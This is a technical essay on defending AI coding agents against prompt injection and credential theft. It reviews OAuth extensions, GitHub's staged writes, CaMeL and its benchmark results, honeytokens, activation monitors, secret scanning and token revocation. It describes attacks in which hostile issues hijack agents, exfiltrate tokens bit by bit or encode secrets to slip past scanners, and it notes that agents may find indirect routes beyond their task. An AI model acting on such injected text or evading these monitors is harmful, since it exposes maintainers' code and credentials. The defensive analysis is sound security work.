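Permission to make payments doesn't normally specify the amount or the recipient. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) lets the client include such details in its request. In the main example, the client asks to pay €123.50 to Merchant A and gives the merchant's account number. The authorization server shows the user the request and, if the user agrees, issues a token tied to those details. The bank's payment server enforces them, so it refuses the payment if the client later changes the recipient.

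If GitHub supported this for comments, the triage agent could request permission to post a particular reply on issue 812, and GitHub would reject a comment with different text or on a different issue. The token would then limit the content of the request, which a DPoP proof does not cover.

However, the agent writes the description, so if a hostile issue has already taken over the agent, the agent will describe the reply the attacker wants. The protection depends on a person or a separate program checking the description before the authorization server issues the token.

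If a client asks in one entry to read and write both contacts and photos, it gets all four combinations. To only read contacts and only write photos, it has to make two entries. There is also no standard way to tell whether one description permits more than another, because each service defines its own fields. A server has to know what those fields mean to issue a narrower token from an earlier approval.

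Clients also have to learn each service's fields separately. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from June, proposes a way for clients to discover them automatically. Until something like it is in use, detailed authorization will probably work best in areas such as open banking, where many services need to describe the same few transactions.

### Asking the user to log in again

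A server can also accept routine requests on an old login but require a recent one for sensitive actions. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470), standardise how it asks. Suppose GitHub used their protocol and the triage agent tried to change the project's code:

1. The agent sends the request with its usual token.
2. GitHub refuses, and states how recent the login must be or which login method it requires.
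3. The agent's client sends the maintainer to the authorization server.
4. The maintainer logs in, and the client receives a new token that records when and how they did so.
5. The client repeats the request with the new token, and GitHub accepts it.

Renewing a token doesn't change the recorded login time, so a hijacked agent can't use a refresh token to meet the requirement for a recent login. A silent login doesn't count either, because the protocol requires the user to respond to a prompt. If the agent tries to change code while the maintainer is asleep, the request fails.

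But a fresh login is only evidence that the maintainer was there. If GitHub accepts logins up to five minutes old and the maintainer logs in to approve a legitimate fix, a hijacked agent can use the same token for other sensitive requests during those five minutes. Bertocci and Campbell give an example with a five-second limit, which leaves little time for misuse but would require a login for almost every sensitive action. A server could protect tokens better by combining a recent login with a detailed description of the transaction, so that the token allows only what the maintainer saw.

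### Anthropic's objection to narrow scopes

Narrow tokens are justified by the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. When Anthropic moved tokens out of its agents' sandboxes, it called narrow scoping "an obvious mitigation" but objected that this approach relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token. That assumption may stop being true as Claude becomes more capable.

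Clinejection shows that this worry is reasonable. Cline's triage agent had only a restricted GitHub token, but an attacker could still use the agent to reach the publishing tokens through the shared cache. A more capable model could find more of these indirect routes, either for an attacker or in a misguided attempt to finish its task.

The objection is weaker when a token lacks a permission altogether. If the triage agent's token can't read a private repository, a more capable model using that token can't read it either, unless it finds another token or a flaw in GitHub. Removing access to private code therefore relies on a safer assumption than allowing an action because it looks harmless.

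Anthropic's alternative keeps the token out of the agent's reach, but a hijacked agent can still use it through the proxy. The maintainer has good reason both to do this and to limit what the token can do. If only one is practical, limiting the token is more useful against misuse during a session.

### GitHub's staged writes

GitHub's Agentic Workflows run the agent in a job with read-only permissions, so it has no direct write access. To post a comment or propose a code change, the agent uses a tool that saves the proposal without carrying it out. After the agent finishes, other programs determine what happens to the saved proposals.

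Fixed rules filter the agent's proposed GitHub actions by type, number and content. The workflow's author might allow labels and comments but no code changes, or limit the agent to three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run. The rules can also remove web addresses and anything that looks like a secret. A separate job with no write permissions then uses an AI model to check for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. If the model flags a threat, the workflow stops before anything changes on GitHub.

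If the proposals pass, separate jobs carry them out, each with only the permissions it needs. The job that adds labels can write to issues but not to code. The agent never has the write token and has stopped running by the time a job uses it.

This lets the maintainer limit the agent to proposing labels, which GitHub's permissions alone can't do. A hijacker could then do little worse than mislabel bugs. If the maintainer also wants replies, they could allow one comment per run, which would at least prevent a flood of spam.

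Staged writes are less effective at protecting private code. Suppose the agent can read a private repository and a hostile issue makes it quote a file in its reply. The rules allow a single comment, and the proposed one might contain no web address or recognisable secret. The AI check might detect the private code, but by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, and it reads text that the attacker may have influenced. Denying the agent's read-only token access to private repositories would be safer.

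GitHub acknowledges that staging can't make up for incorrect permissions or a flaw in the isolation beneath it. An agent may also affect other programs without making a proposal, as Cline's could through the shared cache. In March 2026, GitHub was planning further controls based on whether a repository is public or private and on who wrote the text.

### How CaMeL follows data from place to place

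GitHub's rules examine a proposed comment but not where its text came from. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks the text's origin. It enforces its rules in ordinary software outside the language model, so a prompt injection can't override them.

Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how CaMeL developed from the Dual LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model receives the user's request and plans what to do, but never sees text from outside sources. A quarantined model reads that text but can't use any tools, so it can't act on a hostile instruction in an email.

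Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this arrangement. Suppose the user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But if someone has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant would then send the document to the attacker.

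To close the gap, the privileged model in CaMeL writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. Willison gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder:

1. The program fetches the email, and the interpreter marks it as untrusted.
2. The quarantined model extracts an address. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
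3. Before the program sends the reminder, the interpreter checks its policy, which allows sending only to trusted recipients. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, the system can ask the user.

The interpreter attaches these marks, which the designers call capabilities, to every value in the program. They record where the value came from and who may read it. (Hardy's capability was a reference that carried permission to use a file, so the word has a somewhat different meaning here.)

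The triage agent's plan might be to read each new issue, choose a label from a fixed list, search for duplicates and post a reply. A hostile issue could influence the label or the wording of the reply, but it couldn't add a step that opens a private repository. Even if the maintainer had asked the agent to read private code, a policy could keep any text derived from that code out of public comments. A token's scopes can't express that rule because they permit or forbid each action separately.

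But the triage agent also runs code to check whether a bug is real, and the steps for reproducing a bug are usually in the issue. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a basic limit of such designs, which struggle when untrusted text specifies the actions that the task requires. A shell makes the problem worse, because it is easy to write a policy for a tool that posts a comment but much harder to say in advance what an arbitrary command will do.

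### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Researchers have mostly tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks, banking, messaging and travel bookings while exposed to text planted to redirect them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. In later tests, other researchers found strong security but mostly lower completion rates.

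*SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies off and then on. With the policies off, CaMeL still separates the two models but doesn't check the data that the plan passes to tools.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, full benchmark | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
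| *The LLMbda Calculus*, GPT-5.2, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, GPT-5.2, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 (38%) |

Both works propose competing systems, so their versions of CaMeL may understate its performance. Still, in the banking results, turning on the policies stopped the five attacks out of 622 that had still succeeded, but roughly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. The policies might help more against a determined attacker than against AgentDojo's prepared attacks.

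Most of the protection came from making the plan before reading any untrusted data. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that wouldn't normally appear in the agent's plan. If the user only wants a summary of recent payments, for example, the plan has no step that sends money. This protection failed in one task, which was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that carried out any instructions in the file, including an attacker's.

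Any system of this kind also has difficulty when the user asks the agent to pay a bill as a file directs and an attacker has replaced the payment details in the file. The agent does exactly what the user asked. Software that tracks data can refuse all payments based on files, but it can't tell a false bill from a real one. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case.

CaMeL also requires models to read and write much more text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that, for the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input text tokens and 2.73 times as many output text tokens as an undefended agent. The user or their company also has to write and update the policies.

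### Later work on CaMeL

The system in *The LLMbda Calculus* is designed to recover the lost tasks by letting the privileged model mark certain data flows as acceptable while writing the plan, before outside text can influence it. With GPT-5.2, the system completed 36 of 48 banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of its 1,296 attacked runs failed, both on the task of making a payment according to instructions in a file.

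*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before it starts. CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a forbidden step near the end can waste all the work before it. The CaMeLoT system converts the plan into a model of every path the program could take and tests it against rules about order, such as requiring approval before a security team disconnects a computer. If a path breaks a rule, the system sends a description of the problem to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. The method can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops.

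Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for many possible situations in advance. On a benchmark of computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add new actions, but could use a fake button to steer the agent down a harmful path that was already in the plan.

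CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read a database that contained a hostile instruction, and a coordinating agent handled the result as untrusted data. But the coordinator then included that data in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the data to the attacker.

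Peters-Gill and colleagues propose giving each agent one channel for instructions and another for untrusted data. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with the two channels. These figures are averages over five models, one of which resisted every attack even without CaMeL. They turned off CaMeL's data policies, so the results cover only attempts to change what the agents do.

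The loss in task completion seems to shrink as models improve. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The two channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest models.

### Tokens that narrow as agents pass them on

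An agent that delegates work to another agent also has to decide how much authority to pass on. If the triage agent gives a helper its own token, an attacker who takes over the helper through a hostile issue can do everything the triage agent can do. OAuth lets a client ask the authorization server for a token with fewer permissions than the user approved. But the client has to make a new request for each narrower token, and the server needs rules for what counts as fewer permissions.

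*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes tokens whose permissions agents can narrow themselves. Each token is a signed record of who granted the authority, which agent received it, where the agent may use it, what limits apply and when it expires. An agent that delegates part of a task signs a new token linked to its own. The service that receives the last token checks the whole chain and refuses the request if any agent has passed on more authority than it received.

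In one example, a user gives a travel agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000. Atlas authorizes a flight agent to reserve seats costing up to $1,500, but not to pay for them. Once the user approves the whole trip, Atlas withdraws the reservation tokens and issues new ones for the purchases. If a malicious web page hijacks the flight agent before then, the attacker can reserve unwanted seats but can't buy them.

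Checking that each token is narrower than the one it came from doesn't limit the total they allow. Atlas could give four agents tokens for $1,500 each. Each token would be within the original $5,000 limit, but together they would allow $6,000. Some trusted program would have to keep a running total. Services would also need to agree on what "narrower" means for each kind of task, which is also a problem for detailed OAuth requests.

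The signing keys stay in a wallet, a separate program that could use secure hardware. An agent can ask the wallet to present a credential to a service but can't read the keys. A hijacked agent could still ask the wallet for something within the agent's limits, as it could with other proxies.

Little of this is ready to use. Published OAuth standards cover naming a server, describing a transaction and asking for a new login, but each service has to adopt them. Subramanian and Sengupta describe a worked scenario, with a wallet that runs in the user's browser, but report no security tests or measurements. They leave payment to the companies that handle it and list several possible ways to revoke tokens without choosing one. The maintainer can't use such tokens with GitHub today, but can get some of the same benefit by giving each agent its own fine-grained token.

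### When human approval helps

All these systems eventually receive a request that their rules can't settle, and most then ask a person to approve or reject it. Requiring approval can stop a hijacked agent at the last moment, but only if the person reads the request and can tell that something is wrong.

The CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among the system's limitations. Willison describes the danger as people saying yes to everything because the system asks for approval so often. Even experts are vulnerable, and he gives the example of the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Tallam and Miller also warn that people approve prompts by reflex. Neither paper measures how often people approve without reading, so it is hard to say how much protection a prompt adds.

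Even a fairly careful maintainer may approve a harmful prompt if an attacker can cause enough of them. If each prompt has an independent one-in-20 chance of being approved unread, and an attacker causes 20 harmful prompts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A limit on the number of proposals per run, like GitHub's, therefore makes a mistaken approval less likely as well as protecting the repository directly.

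Asking for approval less often should help people pay attention to each request. Tallam and Miller suggest letting agents read open data without asking, requiring a quick confirmation for some changes within the user's own files, and reserving stronger approval for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. This doesn't quite suit the triage agent, because every reply it posts is public and would need the stronger approval. Its maintainer might let fixed rules handle ordinary replies, and require approval only when the agent tries to change code, create a credential or publish something from a private repository.

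The wording of the prompt matters as much as how often it appears. The maintainer learns almost nothing from "Allow the agent to use GitHub?" because the agent uses GitHub all day. A useful prompt would show the full text of the reply, with a notice that it will be public and that 30 lines of it come from a private repository. It would also identify the issue the agent was reading when it wrote the reply. The maintainer could then see that a stranger's bug report had led the agent to try to publish private code.

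The agent must not write the approval prompt, because a hijacked agent could describe a harmful action as a routine one. A separate program should build the prompt from the actual request and send exactly what the approver agreed to. Lodderstedt and colleagues require something close to this in OAuth, where the authorization server must show the user everything the client has asked for. If the agent can control what appears on the approver's screen, the prompt should appear on another device, such as a phone.

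Some requests are too complicated to approve reliably, however good the approval prompt is. A maintainer can recognise private code in a short reply but may miss a harmful line in a 2,000-line change, especially if the agent's summary sounds sensible. For changes like that, it would be better to withhold write permission from the agent and have a person review the code at their own pace before anyone merges it.

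## Detecting leaks and revoking tokens

If a hostile issue gets past every rule and the maintainer approves the triage agent's harmful request without reading it, the maintainer can then only discover the attack, ideally soon, and revoke any tokens the attacker can still use.

### Honeytokens

A honeytoken is a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The maintainer might leave a fake cloud key in a configuration file on the triage agent's machine. If a hijacked agent collects credentials and sends them to an attacker, the attacker will probably try the fake key, which sets off an alert. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) points out that this works even if nobody noticed the original theft, and that the attempt can reveal the attacker's infrastructure.

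Weinberg treats any use of a honeytoken as unambiguous evidence of a violation. The evidence is slightly weaker with coding agents, because if a tool fails to log in, an agent might try a key it found in a file even though no attacker prompted it. The maintainer would still want to know about such an attempt.

An attacker who recognises a honeytoken can avoid it. Many tools generate honeytokens from a template. A fake Amazon key may therefore have the right format but a generic user name, while the company's real keys have names that match its services. PHANTOM builds the company's own domain, service names and server addresses into each honeytoken. Weinberg compared 32 PHANTOM honeytokens with 32 made from templates. On average, three simulated scanners had a 13% chance of flagging a PHANTOM honeytoken, compared with 39.1% for one made from a template.

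Weinberg also reports that "human acceptance" rose from 6.2% to 100%, but calculated this with a formula rather than by testing people. More than half of the formula's weight went to how well a honeytoken fitted the organisation, which PHANTOM is designed to improve. Nobody has yet shown that these honeytokens would fool an experienced attacker.

Honeytokens also can't detect misuse within the agent's own session. An attacker who gets the triage agent to quote private code relies on the agent's real login and has no reason to use a fake one.

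### Monitoring the model before it answers

A honeytoken in a file triggers an alert only when someone tries to use it. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tried to detect leaks earlier, while the model is still processing its prompt. In their threat model, the prompt contains both credentials and outside text in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. The attacker can ask for a credential outright, in an encoded form, or a little at a time over several turns. The attacker may know about the defences but doesn't know their exact settings and can't alter the model or the monitors.

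Their system puts honeytokens in the prompt and searches the model's output for them. If the prompt contains *m* real credentials and *k* honeytokens, and the attacker picks one at random, the chance of detection is

*k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*),

where *β* is the chance that the search misses a leaked honeytoken. With one real credential, four honeytokens and the 1% miss rate from their tests, this comes to 79%. It could fall to zero if something in the prompt shows the attacker which credential is real.

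The system also monitors activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. It reads them at the end of the prompt, from roughly the last quarter of the model's layers. These models process text from left to right, so only activations that come after both the credential and the instruction can reflect both. The monitor measures how far the activations are from the average for 500 harmless prompts, and a small neural network turns those distances into a decision. The system can then stop the model before it writes anything. In the tests, the monitor also worked on encodings absent from its training data.

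Chauhan and Revankar tested the monitor on four small open models: two sizes of Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It needs access to a model's internals, which users of closed models don't have, so for those they tested the system without it. These are the results for single-turn attacks, with false alarms measured on 1,000 harmless prompts:

| Defence | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
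| Searching the output for honeytokens | 30% | 0% |
| Filtering the input | 60% | 15% |
| Activation monitor alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Whole system without the activation monitor | 71% | 0.8% |
| Whole system | 94% | 1.8% |

A coding agent may call its model hundreds of times for one request. If the 1.8% false-alarm rate applied to every call, a task with 100 calls would set off about two false alarms. Chauhan and Revankar also caution that these are laboratory results. They had placed the credentials in the prompts, so they could specify where the monitor should check.

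An attacker can extract a credential one character per turn, so that no single reply looks like a credential. To catch these slow leaks, the system keeps a running total of estimated leakage for each conversation. For each reply, a trained model estimates how many bits the reply reveals about the secret by comparing how well it fits the real secret and 16 false ones. The system blocks the reply that brings the total up to a set budget, which was ten bits in the main test. One reply can score at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, so reaching that budget takes at least three replies. The true leakage may be higher than the estimate, so the budget doesn't guarantee a limit on how much leaks.

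On 50 invented conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight small leaks, this method detected 90% of the attacks and blocked nothing by mistake. A safety classifier that judged each turn separately detected 12%. The conversations the method missed had early leaks and ended before the total reached the budget. An attacker could also start new conversations to reset the total.

### Credentials in tool calls

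Chauhan and Revankar left out credentials that an agent passes in tool-call arguments, an omission they call a "severe structural blind spot". These arguments are the inputs the agent gives a tool, such as the text of a comment to post or an entire shell command. They therefore left out the most likely way for an agent with a shell to exfiltrate a token.

They recommend running the same checks on tool-call arguments before the tool acts on them. That would help if the agent copied a token into a command. But a command can also refer to a file or an environment variable, whose contents the shell reads only when the command runs. The token may then never appear in anything the model reads or writes, so finding it requires inspecting the data that leaves the machine. The activation monitor might still react to a suspicious request, but Chauhan and Revankar tested it only with the credentials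 in the prompt.

### Secret scanning

In August 2025, GitHub started scanning tool calls to its hosted MCP server, which agents use to work with issues and repositories. If a hostile issue leads the triage agent to paste the maintainer's token into a public comment through this server, GitHub can recognise the token's format and block the call. The agent receives an explanation, and the user gets a link to bypass the block if the secret was included intentionally.

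The scanning initially covered only public repositories. According to GitHub's current documentation, it is now also on by default for private repositories covered by GitHub Advanced Security, a paid product. Another scanning tool, which GitHub (2026) made generally available in May, checks code for secrets before a developer commits it, but only when someone asks the agent to run it. This helps prevent accidental leaks, but a hijacked agent can skip the scan.

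A scanner that looks for known patterns will miss some secrets. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope*, automatic blocking covers only the most identifiable patterns because the others cause too many false alarms. Blocking may also miss older versions of a token, and it skips uploads larger than 50 MB to public repositories. For credentials that come in pairs, such as an Amazon key and its ID, the scanner raises an alert only if both are in the same file. A company's own tokens may have a format that no pattern covers. An attacker can also have the agent encode a secret or split it up, and in Chauhan and Revankar's tests, several such changes made text-based detectors less accurate.

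GitHub acknowledges that its scanning can't stop leaks of data that has no recognizable format, or leaks through channels it doesn't scan. For example, it can't recognize private source code, and it doesn't check data that a shell command sends directly to another server, because that data never passes through GitHub's MCP server.

GitHub can also look for secrets that have already leaked. Companies on its enterprise plan can have it monitor public repositories across the site, including pull request comments, for secrets associated with their staff. They can then revoke a token that an agent has posted in someone else's project.

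### Reconstructing an incident from logs

Logs can help investigators work out what an attacker did after a leak. According to GitHub, the firewall in its Agentic Workflows records the sites that the agent contacts, the model proxy records details of each exchange with the model, and the MCP gateway records each tool call. GitHub also records potentially sensitive actions inside the agent's container, such as reading environment variables.

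Suppose the maintainer finds private code in one of the triage agent's public replies. The gateway's log could show that the agent read issue 812, opened a file in a private repository and then proposed the reply. That order would suggest that issue 812 caused the leak but wouldn't prove it, because the agent may have read hostile text earlier. The harness's record of the conversation would help the maintainer check for such text. The firewall's log would show whether the agent had also contacted an unfamiliar site. If the agent had read the environment variables, the maintainer should replace any secrets in them.

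These logs cover only the agent's environment. If the attacker copied a token and used it elsewhere, only the service that accepted the token can have a record of that use. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, would require identity services to monitor how clients use tokens. Warning signs include use from an unfamiliar device, or from two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time available. The draft would also require tamper-resistant logs, which are especially important for agents because a hijacked agent could rewrite any log it can access and edit.

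Unusual use of a stolen token can be detected quickly. After someone used a stolen npm token to publish an unauthorised release of Cline, the security company StepSecurity detected it within 14 minutes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. StepSecurity says one clue was that a user account had published the release by hand, whereas an automated job had published the earlier ones. Cline's corrected version came out nearly eight hours after the bad one, so most of the exposure came after the first detection.

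### Refresh-token rotation

Expiry ends a thief's access even if nobody notices the theft. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour. Refresh tokens usually last much longer, so servers need a way to notice when someone has stolen one. The IETF's security guidance for OAuth requires servers to either bind public clients' refresh tokens to a key or rotate them. Under rotation, which replaces the refresh token at every renewal, the server also remembers which token replaced which:

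1. At 12:00 the client renews its access and receives refresh token B.
2. At 12:10 a thief who has copied B uses it, and the server gives the thief refresh token C.
3. At 13:00 the client, which still has B, tries to renew again.
4. The server recognises B as an old token, so it knows that two parties have used it. It can't tell which of them is the thief, so it revokes C, and the maintainer has to log in again.

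In this example, the thief has 50 minutes before the server detects anything, because detection depends on the client's next renewal. If the thief had renewed again at 12:55, the resulting one-hour access token might have worked until 13:55, since revoking a refresh token doesn't necessarily cancel access tokens the server has already issued. If the maintainer had shut the agent down at 12:05, the client would not have presented B again, and the thief could have kept renewing unnoticed.

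### Revocation

How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how the resource server checks tokens. If it checks the token with the authorization server on every request, revocation can take effect at the next one. If the token itself records what the client may do, the resource server can accept it without contacting the authorization server, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that immediate revocation everywhere isn't always possible in such systems. Short-lived access tokens limit the delay, because the authorization server can refuse the next renewal. Galluzzo and Regenscheid also suggest two draft standards for faster revocation, Token Status List and Global Token Revocation.

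Revocation can also fail through human error, as it did when Cline deleted the wrong npm token. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that nobody noticed because staff checked npm's list of the organisation's tokens, which showed none active but didn't include the exposed token. According to Snyk, Cline had even replaced its credentials a second time, on 11 February, after a report that some might still be valid. Testing whether npm still accepted the exposed token would probably have revealed the mistake.

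### The exposure window

A thief can use a copied token until it expires or until someone detects the theft and revokes the token, whichever comes first:

exposure = min(*L*, *D* + *R*),

where *L* is the time left before the token expires, *D* is the time until someone detects the theft and *R* is the time they then take to revoke the token.

Suppose a thief copies a new one-hour token and a new one-year key at the same moment. The maintainer discovers both thefts after three days and takes two hours to revoke the credentials, so *D* + *R* is 74 hours. The one-hour token is exposed for min(1, 74) = 1 hour, and the one-year key for min(8,760, 74) = 74 hours. The table also shows exposure with faster detection and with no detection.

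| Time to detect and revoke | One-hour token | One-year key |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 74 hours | 1 hour | 74 hours |
| Nobody detects the theft | 1 hour | 1 year |

A short lifetime helps most when detection is slow. If the maintainer can react within 20 minutes and revocation takes effect at once, the two credentials are equally exposed. A GitHub personal access token with no expiry date has no *L*, so its exposure depends entirely on how soon someone notices the leak and revokes the token.

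If the attacker stole Cline's npm token when the signs of cache tampering appeared, the token had been exposed for at least two weeks before the unauthorised release.

### While the attacker keeps access

If the attacker still controls the agent, however, *L* has to be the time until the session ends, because the client keeps renewing its access token. If the triage agent runs all week and the maintainer again needs 74 hours to end the attack, the attacker has all 74 hours, as with the one-year key.

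Adventures in Nodeland describes an attack that did not involve prompt injection. Someone tricked Jason Saayman, who maintains the JavaScript library Axios, into installing malware, then took over his logged-in browser sessions and used them to publish. Shorter-lived tokens would have done little to stop this, because the attacker could use whatever login was current.

Revoking the token may not end the attack if the hijacked agent is still running and a vault like Anthropic's gives it the replacement. The maintainer should stop the agent first, then revoke its tokens and any credentials it created during the attack. Before restarting the agent with a new token, they should remove the hostile issue and any files or cached data the agent could have altered.
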